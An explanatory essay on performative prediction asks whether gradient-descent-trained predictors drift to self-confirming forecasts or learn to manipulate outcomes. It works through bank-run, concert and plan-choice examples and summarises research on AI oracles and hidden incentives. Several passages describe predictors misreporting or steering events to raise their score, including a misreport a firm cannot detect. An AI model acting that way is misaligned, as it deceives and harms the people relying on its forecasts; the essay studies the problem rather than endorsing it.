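# Whether gradient descent selects self-confirming or manipulative predictions

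## What is the question, and what terms does it need?

A published prediction can change the event it is about. Suppose a newspaper uses an AI system to estimate the probability of a run on a certain bank, and prints the estimate every morning. Depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints 5%, most of them leave their money in the bank, and it stays open. If it prints 90%, many of them rush to withdraw, and the bank may fail as a result. Sociologists have written about such self-fulfilling prophecies since the middle of the twentieth century. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example of a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once printed.

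Developers normally train such a system for accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happened and adjusting it so that its forecasts score better. Accuracy can rise in two ways. The system can get better at reading the bank's accounts and the mood of its depositors, as the developers intended. Or its forecasts can make depositors' behaviour easier to forecast, for instance because the printed number is so extreme that nearly everyone reacts the same way. A measure of accuracy does not distinguish between the two. The question is whether the algorithms that train predictors, especially gradient descent, push them towards the second way.

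### Predictors, scores and gradient descent

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or values for events, and that its developers train by scoring those outputs against what happens. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it predicts. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse (a score is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that higher is better). Developers usually lower the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training software calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process many times. Much of the dispute depends on whether the slope includes the prediction's effect on the outcome or treats the outcome as fixed.

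The choice of scoring rule also matters. A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected value is highest only when the predictor reports the true probabilities, provided that the report does not affect the event. Two such rules are common. For a yes-or-no event to which the predictor assigns probability p, the quadratic rule gives 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule gives log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

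If an event has a true probability of 70% and no forecast can influence it, a report of 70% scores 0.58 on average under the quadratic rule. Reports of 50% and 90% both score 0.50, so the honest report does better. But an honest forecaster's average score also depends on the event, and is 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a certainty. (Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms, the figures are about −0.69 and 0.) As long as the forecast cannot influence the event, this gap only reflects how hard the event is to predict. If the forecast can influence the event, the forecaster can raise its average score by making the event more certain, and strict propriety no longer guarantees honesty.

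### The outcome function and its fixed points

The outcome function f takes the announced probability p of an event and gives f(p), the event's true probability after the announcement. For an eclipse, f is flat because the forecast has no effect on whether it happens. For the bank run, f rises with p. For a traffic jam, f may fall as p rises, because some drivers take another route when they hear a forecast of heavy traffic.

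A fixed point, or self-confirming prediction, is a forecast p for which f(p) = p, so it is accurate once its own influence is taken into account. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, and if f responds less than one-for-one to changes in the forecast, there is exactly one. If f is not continuous, there may be none. For example, suppose people take precautions only when the forecast is 50% or more, so the event has an 80% chance after any lower forecast and a 20% chance otherwise. Then no forecast is accurate.

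The same idea applies to predicted quantities. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates fictional companies whose investors and customers respond to profit forecasts. After a forecast is published, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if the published forecast is 6, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. The fixed point is a forecast of 10.5, because 70% of 6 (4.2) plus 60% of 10.5 (6.3) is 10.5.

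"Self-confirming" is best read as a neutral description. Readers can rely on a published forecast only if it is at or near a fixed point, so Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. They grant that one might want more than honesty from a very capable system. Ideally it would not consider how to influence the world at all, or failing that, it would choose good fixed points over bad ones. For example, forecasts of 10% and 90% can both be accurate for the bank, but its depositors would not consider them equally good.

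### Two channels of influence

A prediction's influence can raise accuracy through two channels, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

In one channel, the prediction changes the event it is about, as in the bank run. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender who estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. The effect and the benefit show up in the same score, and f captures all of it.

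In the other channel, the prediction changes the data on which developers will score later predictions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider an article recommender whose operators measure how accurately it predicts clicks. Readers who dislike its recommendations leave, and the recommendations also affect what the remaining readers want to click on. If the readers who stay are more predictable than those who left, accuracy goes up. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs "auto-induced distributional shift" (ADS). ADS can be desirable, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing collisions. The paper's experiments reduce the undesirable case to a minimal problem, in which a bad prediction of one quantity now makes another quantity less variable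 at the next step.

The distinction matters when a predictor is myopic, meaning that its training optimises it only for the present prediction, without regard to later effects. Such a predictor cannot improve its present score through the data channel, because the benefit would arrive after that prediction has been scored. It can still improve that score by changing the event it is predicting. So an argument that training is myopic, even if correct, addresses the recommender case but does not rule out the bank run.

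Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics partly covers both channels. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so the model can change who applies for loans as well as who defaults. But they assume that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. That assumption fails if an earlier model caused some readers to leave for good, because the effect of today's model then depends on which models ran before it.

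### Three results under one name

People use "self-fulfilling prophecy" for three quite different results of training, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

The mildest is drifting into a self-confirming prediction. Suppose that the company from earlier, which would make 6 if no forecast were announced, has a forecaster who announces last year's profit as this year's forecast, while nothing else changes. The forecaster announces 6 and the profit is 7.8. The next forecast is 7.8 and the profit is 8.88. The next profit is about 9.53, and the sequence settles towards 10.5, because a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of 10.5. The procedure doesn't favour 10.5 for being easy to predict, or for any other merit. If there were several fixed points, the starting forecast would help determine which one the sequence reached.

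It is more worrying if training selects among self-confirming predictions for their score. Of the three accurate forecasts for the bank, 60% leaves the most uncertainty and so earns the lowest expected score under the quadratic rule. A training process that moved the newspaper's system to 10% or 90% because they score better would be steering the bank's future, even though every forecast was accurate. *Predictors as Agents*, a 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who suspect each other of plotting. If an AI system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he reads this and spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post claimed that the system would output whichever of the two outcomes was simpler to predict.

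Finally, a predictor may give an inaccurate report because of the report's effect. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, which has a single fixed point at 60%. The honest report of 60% scores 0.52 on average under the quadratic rule. A report of 100% raises the true probability to 80%, so it is off by 20 percentage points, but it scores 0.60 on average. The more extreme report makes the event more predictable, which raises the score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

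Perdomo and colleagues supply terms that distinguish these cases. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. In the last example, that prediction is 100%. A prediction is performatively stable if it has the highest expected score against the outcome distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed. In the same example, that prediction is 60%, because no other report has a higher expected score when the true probability is held at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. A manipulative prediction is one that the training process or the predictor favours because of its effect on outcomes, whether or not it is accurate. This includes both the choice among fixed points for their score and the inaccurate report,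 but excludes drift.

### Incentives: present, revealed, hidden and pursued

Training does not necessarily find a prediction that would score well. Krueger and colleagues define terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

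Their example is the hidden test set. Developers usually set aside some data, train the predictor on the rest, and use the reserved part to measure performance. Predictions that fit the quirks of the reserved data would improve the measured result, so there is an incentive to produce them, but it is hidden because the learner never sees that data. A developer can easily undo this by training fifty versions and keeping whichever does best on the test set. This starts to select for those quirks, even though each version's own training is unchanged.

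The example also shows the difference between hiding an incentive and removing it. When an incentive is hidden, the behaviour would still improve measured performance, and a change to the learning procedure can reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stays the same. Krueger and colleagues tested this by adding a process that copies and tunes whole learners according to their results. Hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. For example, a recommender may well change its readers' tastes even if it has no incentive to do so.

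A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, because another way of improving works better, or through bad luck. A weak learner's failure to manipulate anything is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is hidden from stronger learners. So Krueger and colleagues built extremely simple test problems, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

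In these terms, the newspaper's system has an incentive to steer depositors whenever some steering forecast would score better than its current one. This follows from f and the scoring rule. Whether gradient descent reveals the incentive depends on how the system is trained, and a predictor can drift to a self-confirming forecast while the incentive stays hidden.

### Where the question came from

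Armstrong and O'Rourke studied the problem in AI "oracles", systems that their designers confine to answering questions. Oracles can still influence events, because people act on the answers. They warned in particular against questions where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely, as when a forecast that a share will rise prompts investors to bid up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst about the oracle, modelling it as an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises reward. They therefore took the motive to manipulate as given and studied how to design the reward so that manipulation would not increase it. They did not examine whether ordinary training would produce that motive.

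*Predictors as Agents* argued that a system trained purely for prediction could end up selecting among futures. Its author later added a note at the top withdrawing the argument, reasoning that training a model to match what it observes does not shift weight towards the more predictable future. One commenter on the post thought the answer depended on the learning algorithm. A method that tried many random parameter settings and kept the best performer would have the effect, but a gradient-based method wouldn't necessarily, because it improves predictions only locally.

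Also in 2019, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues argued in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper for a workshop on safe machine learning, that a similar problem can enter through meta-learning, the use of one learning process to tune or select another. A University of Cambridge seminar notice for the paper gives the example of an agent that predicts when someone will want coffee. After learning that the person drinks it in the morning, the agent starts waking them up when they try to sleep in. The paper led to the 2020 work on ADS.

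Perdomo and colleagues (2020) started from a different problem, the routine practice of retraining a model when its data shift. They asked when repeated retraining would converge to performative stability, where further retraining no longer changes the model. Some later researchers wanted more than stability. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out that a stable model can be far from optimal once its effects count, and developed algorithms that take those effects into account directly. Their aim, performative optimality, is sensible for a lender that wants to keep its losses down. Oesterheld and colleagues, who apply the same definitions to AI oracles, treat it as the source of the problem, because a predictor that maximises its expected score in this sense will generally misreport what it believes.

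## What should a predictor report if only its expected score counts?

Suppose a predictor knows the outcome function f exactly and always gives the performatively optimal report, which is the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). Here S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when the event's true probability is q. Oesterheld and colleagues study this predictor as an idealised expert, human or machine. Real training need not produce anything like it, and ordinary gradient descent reaches a different report in the examples below. But the performative optimum shows the size and direction of the incentive to misreport, so it is useful to work out before asking which algorithms follow that incentive.

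### A forecast with a small influence

Suppose a concert has a 70% chance of selling out if the published forecast is 70%. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point, because a few more people hurry to buy tickets. The true chance given a forecast p is then f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), and the only fixed point is 70%. These figures are calculated from the definitions and are not results from the paper.

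The expected score under the quadratic rule equals 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. The first deduction is for inaccuracy and the second is for the event's uncertainty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the same split for the Brier score, a rescaled version of the quadratic rule. The concert's predictor can reduce both deductions because q depends on its prediction, with q = f(p).

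As p rises, the expected score changes at the rate −4(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(4p − 2), where f′(p) is the slope of f. At the best report this rate is zero, so p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5). With the concert's numbers, this becomes 0.8p − 0.56 = 0.2p − 0.1, so the best-scoring report is about 76.7%. The true chance after that report is about 71.3%.

The predictor gains very little by this. Its expected score rises from 0.580 to 0.585, because the deduction for uncertainty falls from 0.420 to 0.409 while the new deduction for inaccuracy is a little under 0.006. But even a tiny exaggeration scores better than the honest report. A report of 71% is off by only 0.8 percentage points, which lowers the score by about 0.0001, while the extra certainty raises it by about 0.0016. For small exaggerations, the benefit grows in proportion to the shift in the event's probability, while the penalty grows with the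 square of the error.

The logarithmic rule gives a similar answer. Under that rule the best report is about 75.2%, when the true chance is about 71.0%.

### Why extreme outcomes score well

The uncertainty deduction 2q(1 − q) is largest when q is 50% and disappears when q is 0 or 100%. So under the quadratic rule, a predictor that can influence the event gains by moving its probability away from 50%. Something similar holds for every strictly proper rule. In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score for honest reports, S(p, p), is a strictly convex function of p. Such a curve bends upwards everywhere, so it is highest where p is 0 or 100%.

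*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022), a forum post that grew into the paper, explains the incentive with a betting market. A trader can buy securities that each pay $1 if the event happens, at steadily rising prices, and stops buying at price p. If the trader can't affect the event, p is the trader's honest probability. But if buying another security makes the event more likely, a trader who already holds many will keep buying past the honest price, because the gain in value of those holdings outweighs the slight loss on the new purchase.

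The mathematics has the same shape. Let g(p) be the stake, meaning the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, for a predictor that has reported p. At any best report strictly between 0 and 100%,

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. It grows with the forecast's influence f′(p) and the stake g(p), and shrinks when g′(p) is large, meaning that the rule punishes small errors heavily. Under the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the stake is zero at 50% and pushes the report away from 50% on either side.

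An extreme forecast isn't always a certain one, though. Consider a rule that gives a score of 2p − p² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens, so it is strictly proper. The bonus doesn't change the best forecast for a forecaster without influence, but it rewards one with influence for making the event happen. Among accurate forecasts, the highest always has the best expected score. Treutlein and colleagues use this rule to show that a strictly proper rule can favour one particular outcome even when the resulting event is less predictable.

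A commenter on the post asked whether some scoring rule could give the same expected score to every honest report, which would remove the incentive to prefer certainty. No strictly proper rule can do this, because the convexity theorem requires the expected score of honest reports to be strictly convex, and a constant function isn't.

### The bank run

The concert example has only one fixed point, while the bank-run example has three. For the bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), where p is the newspaper's forecast of a run. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. The scores below are calculated from this function and the quadratic rule.

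| Forecast | True chance of a run | Deduction for inaccuracy | Deduction for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% has the highest expected score. It overstates the chance of a run by 5.4 points, but it also pushes that chance up to 94.6%, and the added certainty raises the score far more than the error lowers it. The expected score has a second, lower peak near 3%, where the forecast understates the chance of a run and keeps the bank slightly safer than a forecast of 10% would. A predictor that searched only among low forecasts would therefore stop at about 3%, but one that compared all forecasts would report 100%.

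If the newspaper insisted on accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% would tie for the highest expected score. The 60% forecast would score lower because, as Oesterheld and colleagues prove, a fixed point between two others never has the highest score of the three under a strictly proper rule. Whether the lowest or highest fixed point scores better depends on the rule. The rule with the bonus gives 0.01 at 10% and 0.81 at 90%, so the predictor would choose 90%, the forecast that makes a run likely.

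Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 100% brings an infinite penalty if the run doesn't happen. The predictor's best forecast is therefore about 97.3%, at which the true chance of a run is about 93.7%, so it still steers the bank towards failure.

In some cases a best report exists even though no accurate forecast does. In the earlier example, where people take precautions only when the forecast reaches 50%, the best report under the quadratic rule is 50%, which is wrong by 30 points. The predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome here, because the two possible true chances, 80% and 20%, are equally uncertain, so 50% is best because it is the least inaccurate report available.

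### How often is the honest report optimal?

These cases may be unusual, but no strictly proper scoring rule avoids them all. Proposition 1 in Oesterheld and colleagues shows that for any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 100%, there is an outcome function with a slope below 1 and a single fixed point at that probability, for which some other report has a higher expected score.

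Their proof starts with the case where the true probability always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. Convexity guarantees that some report p′ then scores higher than the chosen report p*. Changing f slightly, so that the true probability is always a little closer to p* than any other forecast is, leaves p* as the only fixed point. If the change is small enough, p′ still scores higher than p*. For instance, if f(p) = 0.95p + 0.03, the only accurate forecast is 60%, which scores 0.52 under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 90% produces a true probability of 88.5% and scores 0.796.

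If a report strictly between 0 and 100% is both accurate and optimal, the error p − f(p) is zero, so the equation above requires f′(p) · g(p) = 0. Either the forecast has no influence at exactly that point, or the predictor has no stake there. For example, the concert forecast would be honest if its fixed point were exactly 50%, but at 51% the predictor would already exaggerate. In Theorem 2, Oesterheld and colleagues assume a twice differentiable scoring rule and draw f at random from a distribution over smooth functions in which no particular combination of values and slopes has positive probability (formally, the values and slopes have a joint density with a common upper bound). Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 100% is both a fixed point and performatively optimal.

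The theorem is narrower than it may seem. Its conditions exclude the eclipse and any other event that a forecast can't affect, because f is certain to be flat for those events. "Almost surely" therefore refers to a mathematical distribution of worlds in which forecasts have influence, not to how often real forecasts go wrong. The theorem also counts any inexact report as a failure, even one that is off by a millionth of a point. Finally, it excludes reports of 0 and 100%. A forecast of 100% that made a bank run certain would be accurate and earn the maximum score of 1, even though it would be harmful.

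### How far off can the report be?

By Theorem 3, the gap between the best report and the true probability of a yes-or-no event is at most the slope of f at that report times |g(p)/g′(p)|. Under the quadratic rule, |g(p)/g′(p)| never exceeds one half, so if f changes by at most L points for each point of forecast, the gap is at most L/2. Treutlein and colleagues find numerically that the corresponding limit for the logarithmic rule is about 0.22L.

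With L = 0.2, the quadratic limit is 10 points, and a predictor can reach it. If the concert's fixed point were 87.5% instead of 70%, the best report would be 100% and the true chance 90%. Even a weak influence can thus turn a fairly confident forecast into a claim of certainty. (Scoring rules built to make g(p)/g′(p) very small can shrink the error further, at a price discussed later.)

If L is below 1, Theorem 4 turns this into a bound on the distance between the best report and the fixed point. That distance is at most the report's error plus the distance between f(p) and the fixed point, and this second distance is at most L times the first. Rearranging shows that the best report is no further from the fixed point than its error divided by 1 − L. In the first concert example the error is 5.33 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 6.67 points, which is exactly the distance from 70% to 76.7%.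 The theorem does not apply to the bank example, where the slope of f reaches about 1.2 and there are several fixed points.

As L approaches 1, the second limit becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this. In one of their examples, the only fixed point is 80%. For forecasts below 80%, the true probability rises by 0.97 percentage points for each point the forecast rises, and for forecasts above 80% it stays at 80%. A forecast of 0% makes the true probability 2.4% and has an expected score of 0.952 under the quadratic rule, while the only accurate forecast, 80%, has an expected score of 0.68.

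In this artificial example, the winning forecast is off by only 2.4 points, so anyone checking the predictor's accuracy would find it excellent. Yet the forecast has moved the event's probability from 80% to 2.4%. Small errors are therefore weak evidence that a predictor isn't manipulating the outcome, and Theorem 3 limits how dishonest the predictor can be but not how much it can manipulate.

### The simulations

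Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the errors might typically be. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line functions f with slopes between 0 and 1. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst errors matched the theoretical limits. With steeper slopes the errors got smaller, because f comes close to making every forecast true and the report can't go below 0 or above 100%.

They then studied events with five possible outcomes. To generate f, they randomly drew, for each outcome, the probabilities that would follow if the predictor forecast that outcome with certainty. A mixed forecast produces the corresponding weighted average. They drew 1,000 such functions and stopped 52 runs that hadn't finished within 120 seconds, leaving 948. For each one, they found the best report under the quadratic rule and compared it with the true probabilities and with the fixed point.

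The mean inaccuracy was 0.100 and the mean distance to the fixed point was 0.152, both measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. For example, a prediction that overstates one outcome by about 7 percentage points and understates another by the same amount has an inaccuracy of 0.100. The medians were lower, at 0.076 for inaccuracy and 0.092 for distance, because a long tail of worse runs raised the means. The theoretical limits based on L alone were far too loose here, exceeding the actual inaccuracy by 0.404 on average.

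The location of the fixed point predicted the inaccuracy somewhat better (correlation 0.41) than the strength of the influence did (0.31). Convexity would lead one to expect this, because the predictor has more incentive to make some outcomes likelier when the honest forecast already leans towards them.

The figure of 0.100 describes the simulations and should not be read as an estimate for real forecasts. The random functions give each forecast a strong but arbitrary influence, so predicting an outcome with certainty is no more likely to promote that outcome than any other. Real influence is probably much weaker for most questions and much more systematic for a few, such as bank runs. Straight-line functions also leave out thresholds, where a small change in the forecast triggers a large reaction. Except in degenerate cases, they have only one fixed point, so the predictor never has to choose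 among several. The simulated predictor also knows f perfectly, makes a single forecast and finds the best report exactly. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that influence could compound when a system makes many predictions, which would make the problem worse. A predictor that only partly understands its audience would presumably exploit it less.

### When the influence works differently

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches similar conclusions from a simpler model, in which the forecast changes an event's original probability. In the "drift" version, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the original probability is 70% and it moves one fifth of the way, the model matches the concert example, and Chan's formula for the quadratic rule gives the same forecast of 76.7%.

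In his "reversion" version, an extreme forecast pulls the event back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they have seen a forecast of near-certain victory. Chan finds that the expert then understates probabilities above 50% and overstates those below. If the original probability is 70%, the best report under the quadratic rule is about 64.8%, and the true chance is about 68.3% (again by arithmetic). The less extreme report keeps the true chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. So overconfidence isn't a reliable sign of a manipulative prediction.

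Unlike Oesterheld and colleagues, Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the original probability. In the drift version, the original probability is also the fixed point. In the reversion version, a report of 70% lowers the true chance to 66.8%, and the fixed point, where the forecast is accurate, is about 67.5%. A reader who wants to know what will happen should prefer the fixed point, but Chan's standard makes more sense for someone who wants to know what would have happened without the forecast.

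Chan also adds audits, which penalize the expert more the further the report is from the original probability. They help, but no finite penalty makes the honest report optimal under a strictly proper rule, except when the original probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Like the penalty for inaccuracy, the audit penalty is almost zero close to the honest report. In the concert example, an expected penalty equal to the squared distance (on the scale of the Brier score) would bring the report down from 76.7% to 72.5%. He says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

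Misreporting can also go undetected. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision maker asks for a forecast under each of two options, then takes the option with the higher forecast. Suppose a firm's product has a 50% chance of success under plan A and 25% under plan B. If the predictor reports honestly, the firm chooses plan A and the predictor's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, the firm chooses plan B and the expected score improves to about −0.19, because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. This halves the firm's chance of success, but the forecast for plan B is correct, and the firm has no result for plan A to check the 20% against.

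Each option in this example has a definite chance of success that the forecast can't change, so a correct forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues prove that no standard strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a correct forecast will score best unless one knows something about how the choice depends on the forecast. This holds even if one checks only the forecast for the option taken.

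## Where does ordinary gradient descent settle?

Ordinary supervised training does not lead to performatively optimal reports, such as 76.7% for the concert or 100% for the bank run, because it treats the outcome as fixed when it updates the prediction. The predictor announces p, and the event then happens with probability f(p). The training software records a label, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It then calculates how the score for that label would change if p were slightly higher, and moves p a small step in the direction that raises the score.

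By then the label is just a stored number. Nothing in the calculation reflects the fact that a different p might have led to a different label. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the score is 4(1 − p) when the label is 1 and −4p when it is 0. The label is 1 with probability f(p), so the average slope is

f(p) · 4(1 − p) − (1 − f(p)) · 4p = 4(f(p) − p).

On average, each update therefore moves the forecast p towards f(p), the probability that the forecast has just produced. The average slope is zero only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

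In Oesterheld and colleagues' terms, this is the gradient of S(p, f(p)) with a stop-gradient on f(p). The software treats f(p) as a constant when it takes the derivative, even though f(p) depends on p. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, stress that the order of averaging and taking the gradient matters. Supervised training takes the gradient of the score for each outcome and then averages. Averaging first gives a different answer, because the probabilities used in the average also depend on p.

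The same holds for a neural network, where p depends on many parameters. The software multiplies the slope by the rate at which p changes with each parameter, but it still treats the label as a constant.

### The accuracy term and the influence term

For a yes-or-no event, a differentiable proper scoring rule has the form S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p). Here G(p) is the expected score of an honest report of p, and its slope g(p) is the stake from the previous examples. If q stays fixed, the derivative with respect to p is g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p), which simplifies to g′(p)(q − p). If q depends on the forecast, with q = f(p), the derivative gains the term f′(p)g(p).

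Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version for any number of outcomes. The full gradient of the expected score is

Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p).

In this formula p, f(p) and g(p) are lists with one entry per outcome, Dg and Df are the matrices of their slopes, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The expression Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) is the accuracy term, which corrects errors. The expression Df(p)ᵀg(p) is the influence term, which rewards the forecast for moving the outcome to where the score is higher. Supervised gradient descent contains only the accuracy term. (Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, can estimate both.)

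For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the accuracy term is 4(f(p) − p) and the influence term is (4p − 2)f′(p). Under the earlier rule that adds a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens, the accuracy term is 2(f(p) − p), which has the same sign as under the quadratic rule. Once the label is fixed, the bonus is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect the supervised update, but it would affect a predictor that maximised its expected score.

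### The concert

For the concert, f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), and the accuracy term is −3.2(p − 0.7), which is positive below 70% and negative above it. If the forecast starts at 50% and each update is 0.05 times the average slope, the forecast moves to 53.2%, then 55.9%. It reaches about 69.4% after twenty updates and settles at 70%.

At 70% the influence term is 0.16, so the full gradient would still push the forecast up. The two terms cancel only at 76.7%, where the accuracy term is about −0.213 and the influence term about +0.213. Supervised training that started at 76.7% would lower the forecast to 70% and slightly reduce the expected score. We would not expect this from a process that was exploiting its influence.

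All of this describes average updates. Individual updates never become zero, even at the fixed point. With a step size of 0.01 and a forecast of 70%, a sold-out concert moves the forecast up by 1.2 points, and one that doesn't sell out moves it down by 2.8. The updates balance on average because concerts sell out 70% of the time, but the forecast keeps fluctuating unless the developers reduce the step size during training.

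### The bank run

The bank-run function has three fixed points, and supervised training treats them differently. The table gives the two terms, calculated from the function and the quadratic rule, for several forecasts.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Accuracy term | Influence term | Supervised training | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | −0.64 | stays | down |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.22 | −0.80 | down | down |
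| 55% | 53.8% | −0.05 | +0.25 | down | up |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | +0.49 | stays | up |
| 75% | 77.2% | +0.09 | +1.03 | up | up |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | +1.02 | stays | up |

Supervised training that starts below 60% settles at 10%, and training that starts above 60% settles at 90%. From 55%, supervised training goes down to 10%, while a method that followed the full gradient, which includes the influence term, would climb to 100%. In most rows, the influence term is several times the size of the accuracy term, so it would dominate training if it were included.

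The slope of f explains why 60% is unstable. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so raising the forecast slightly raises the true chance of a run by more. A forecast of 61% produces a true chance of about 61.2%. The forecast is now too low, so training raises it, which raises the true chance further. Similarly, a forecast of 59% produces a true chance of about 58.8%, so training lowers the forecast, which lowers the true chance further. At 10% and 90% the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so a small change in the forecast changes the true chance by less, and training brings the forecast back.

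The forecast's starting point, not its score, determines whether it settles at 10%, where the bank is probably safe, or at 90%, where it probably fails. The dividing line is 60%, even under the rule with the bonus, which strongly favours 90%. In practice, developers would probably begin with historical data, in which runs are rare, so the forecast would start low and settle at 10%. A system first trained on data from a banking crisis might start above 60% and help to keep the crisis going.

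Chance also affects where the forecast settles if it starts close to the dividing line. With a step size of 0.01 and a forecast of 61%, one week without a run lowers the forecast to about 58.6%, and from there the average update moves it towards 10%.

### Retraining and performative stability

Perdomo and colleagues study the same dynamics for whole models, using two idealised procedures. In repeated risk minimisation, developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, and replace the model with the one that fits those data best. In repeated gradient descent, they take one gradient step between deployments. Neither procedure differentiates the distribution D(θ), so both leave out the influence term.

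For a single probability under a strictly proper rule, each round of repeated risk minimisation replaces p with f(p). The concert forecast would go from 50% to 66%, then 69.2%, then 69.8%. The bank forecast takes longer. It goes from 50% to 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and is at about 13.5% after nine rounds.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated risk minimisation reaches a performatively stable model from any starting point. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards by at least some amount γ as the parameters change. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model, so a one-unit change in the parameters may shift the data distribution by at most ε. This shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest total of probability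 times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

For squared error in predicting a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The company whose profit rises by 60% of any increase in the forecast has ε = 0.6 and meets the condition. Each new forecast closes 40% of the remaining gap to the fixed point.

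For repeated gradient descent, Perdomo and colleagues needed a stricter limit on ε. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues extended the result to every ε below γ/β. They also showed that at or above that value, repeated gradient descent fails on some problems for every choice of step sizes. They then studied the more realistic case where the learner sees one example at a time. If the developers deploy the new model after every update, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of deployments, which is the same rate as in ordinary training without feedback. In their experiments, deploying at every step generally worked better when the model's influence on the data was weak, and collecting more examples between deployments worked better when it was strong.

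The bank example has several fixed points, so a theorem that guarantees exactly one can't apply to it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a local version that does. Small gradient steps that start close to a fixed point will converge to it if the point isn't at 0 or 100% and f responds weakly enough there. Under the quadratic rule, "weakly enough" means less than one-for-one. The fixed points at 10% and 90% meet this condition, but the one at 60% doesn't.

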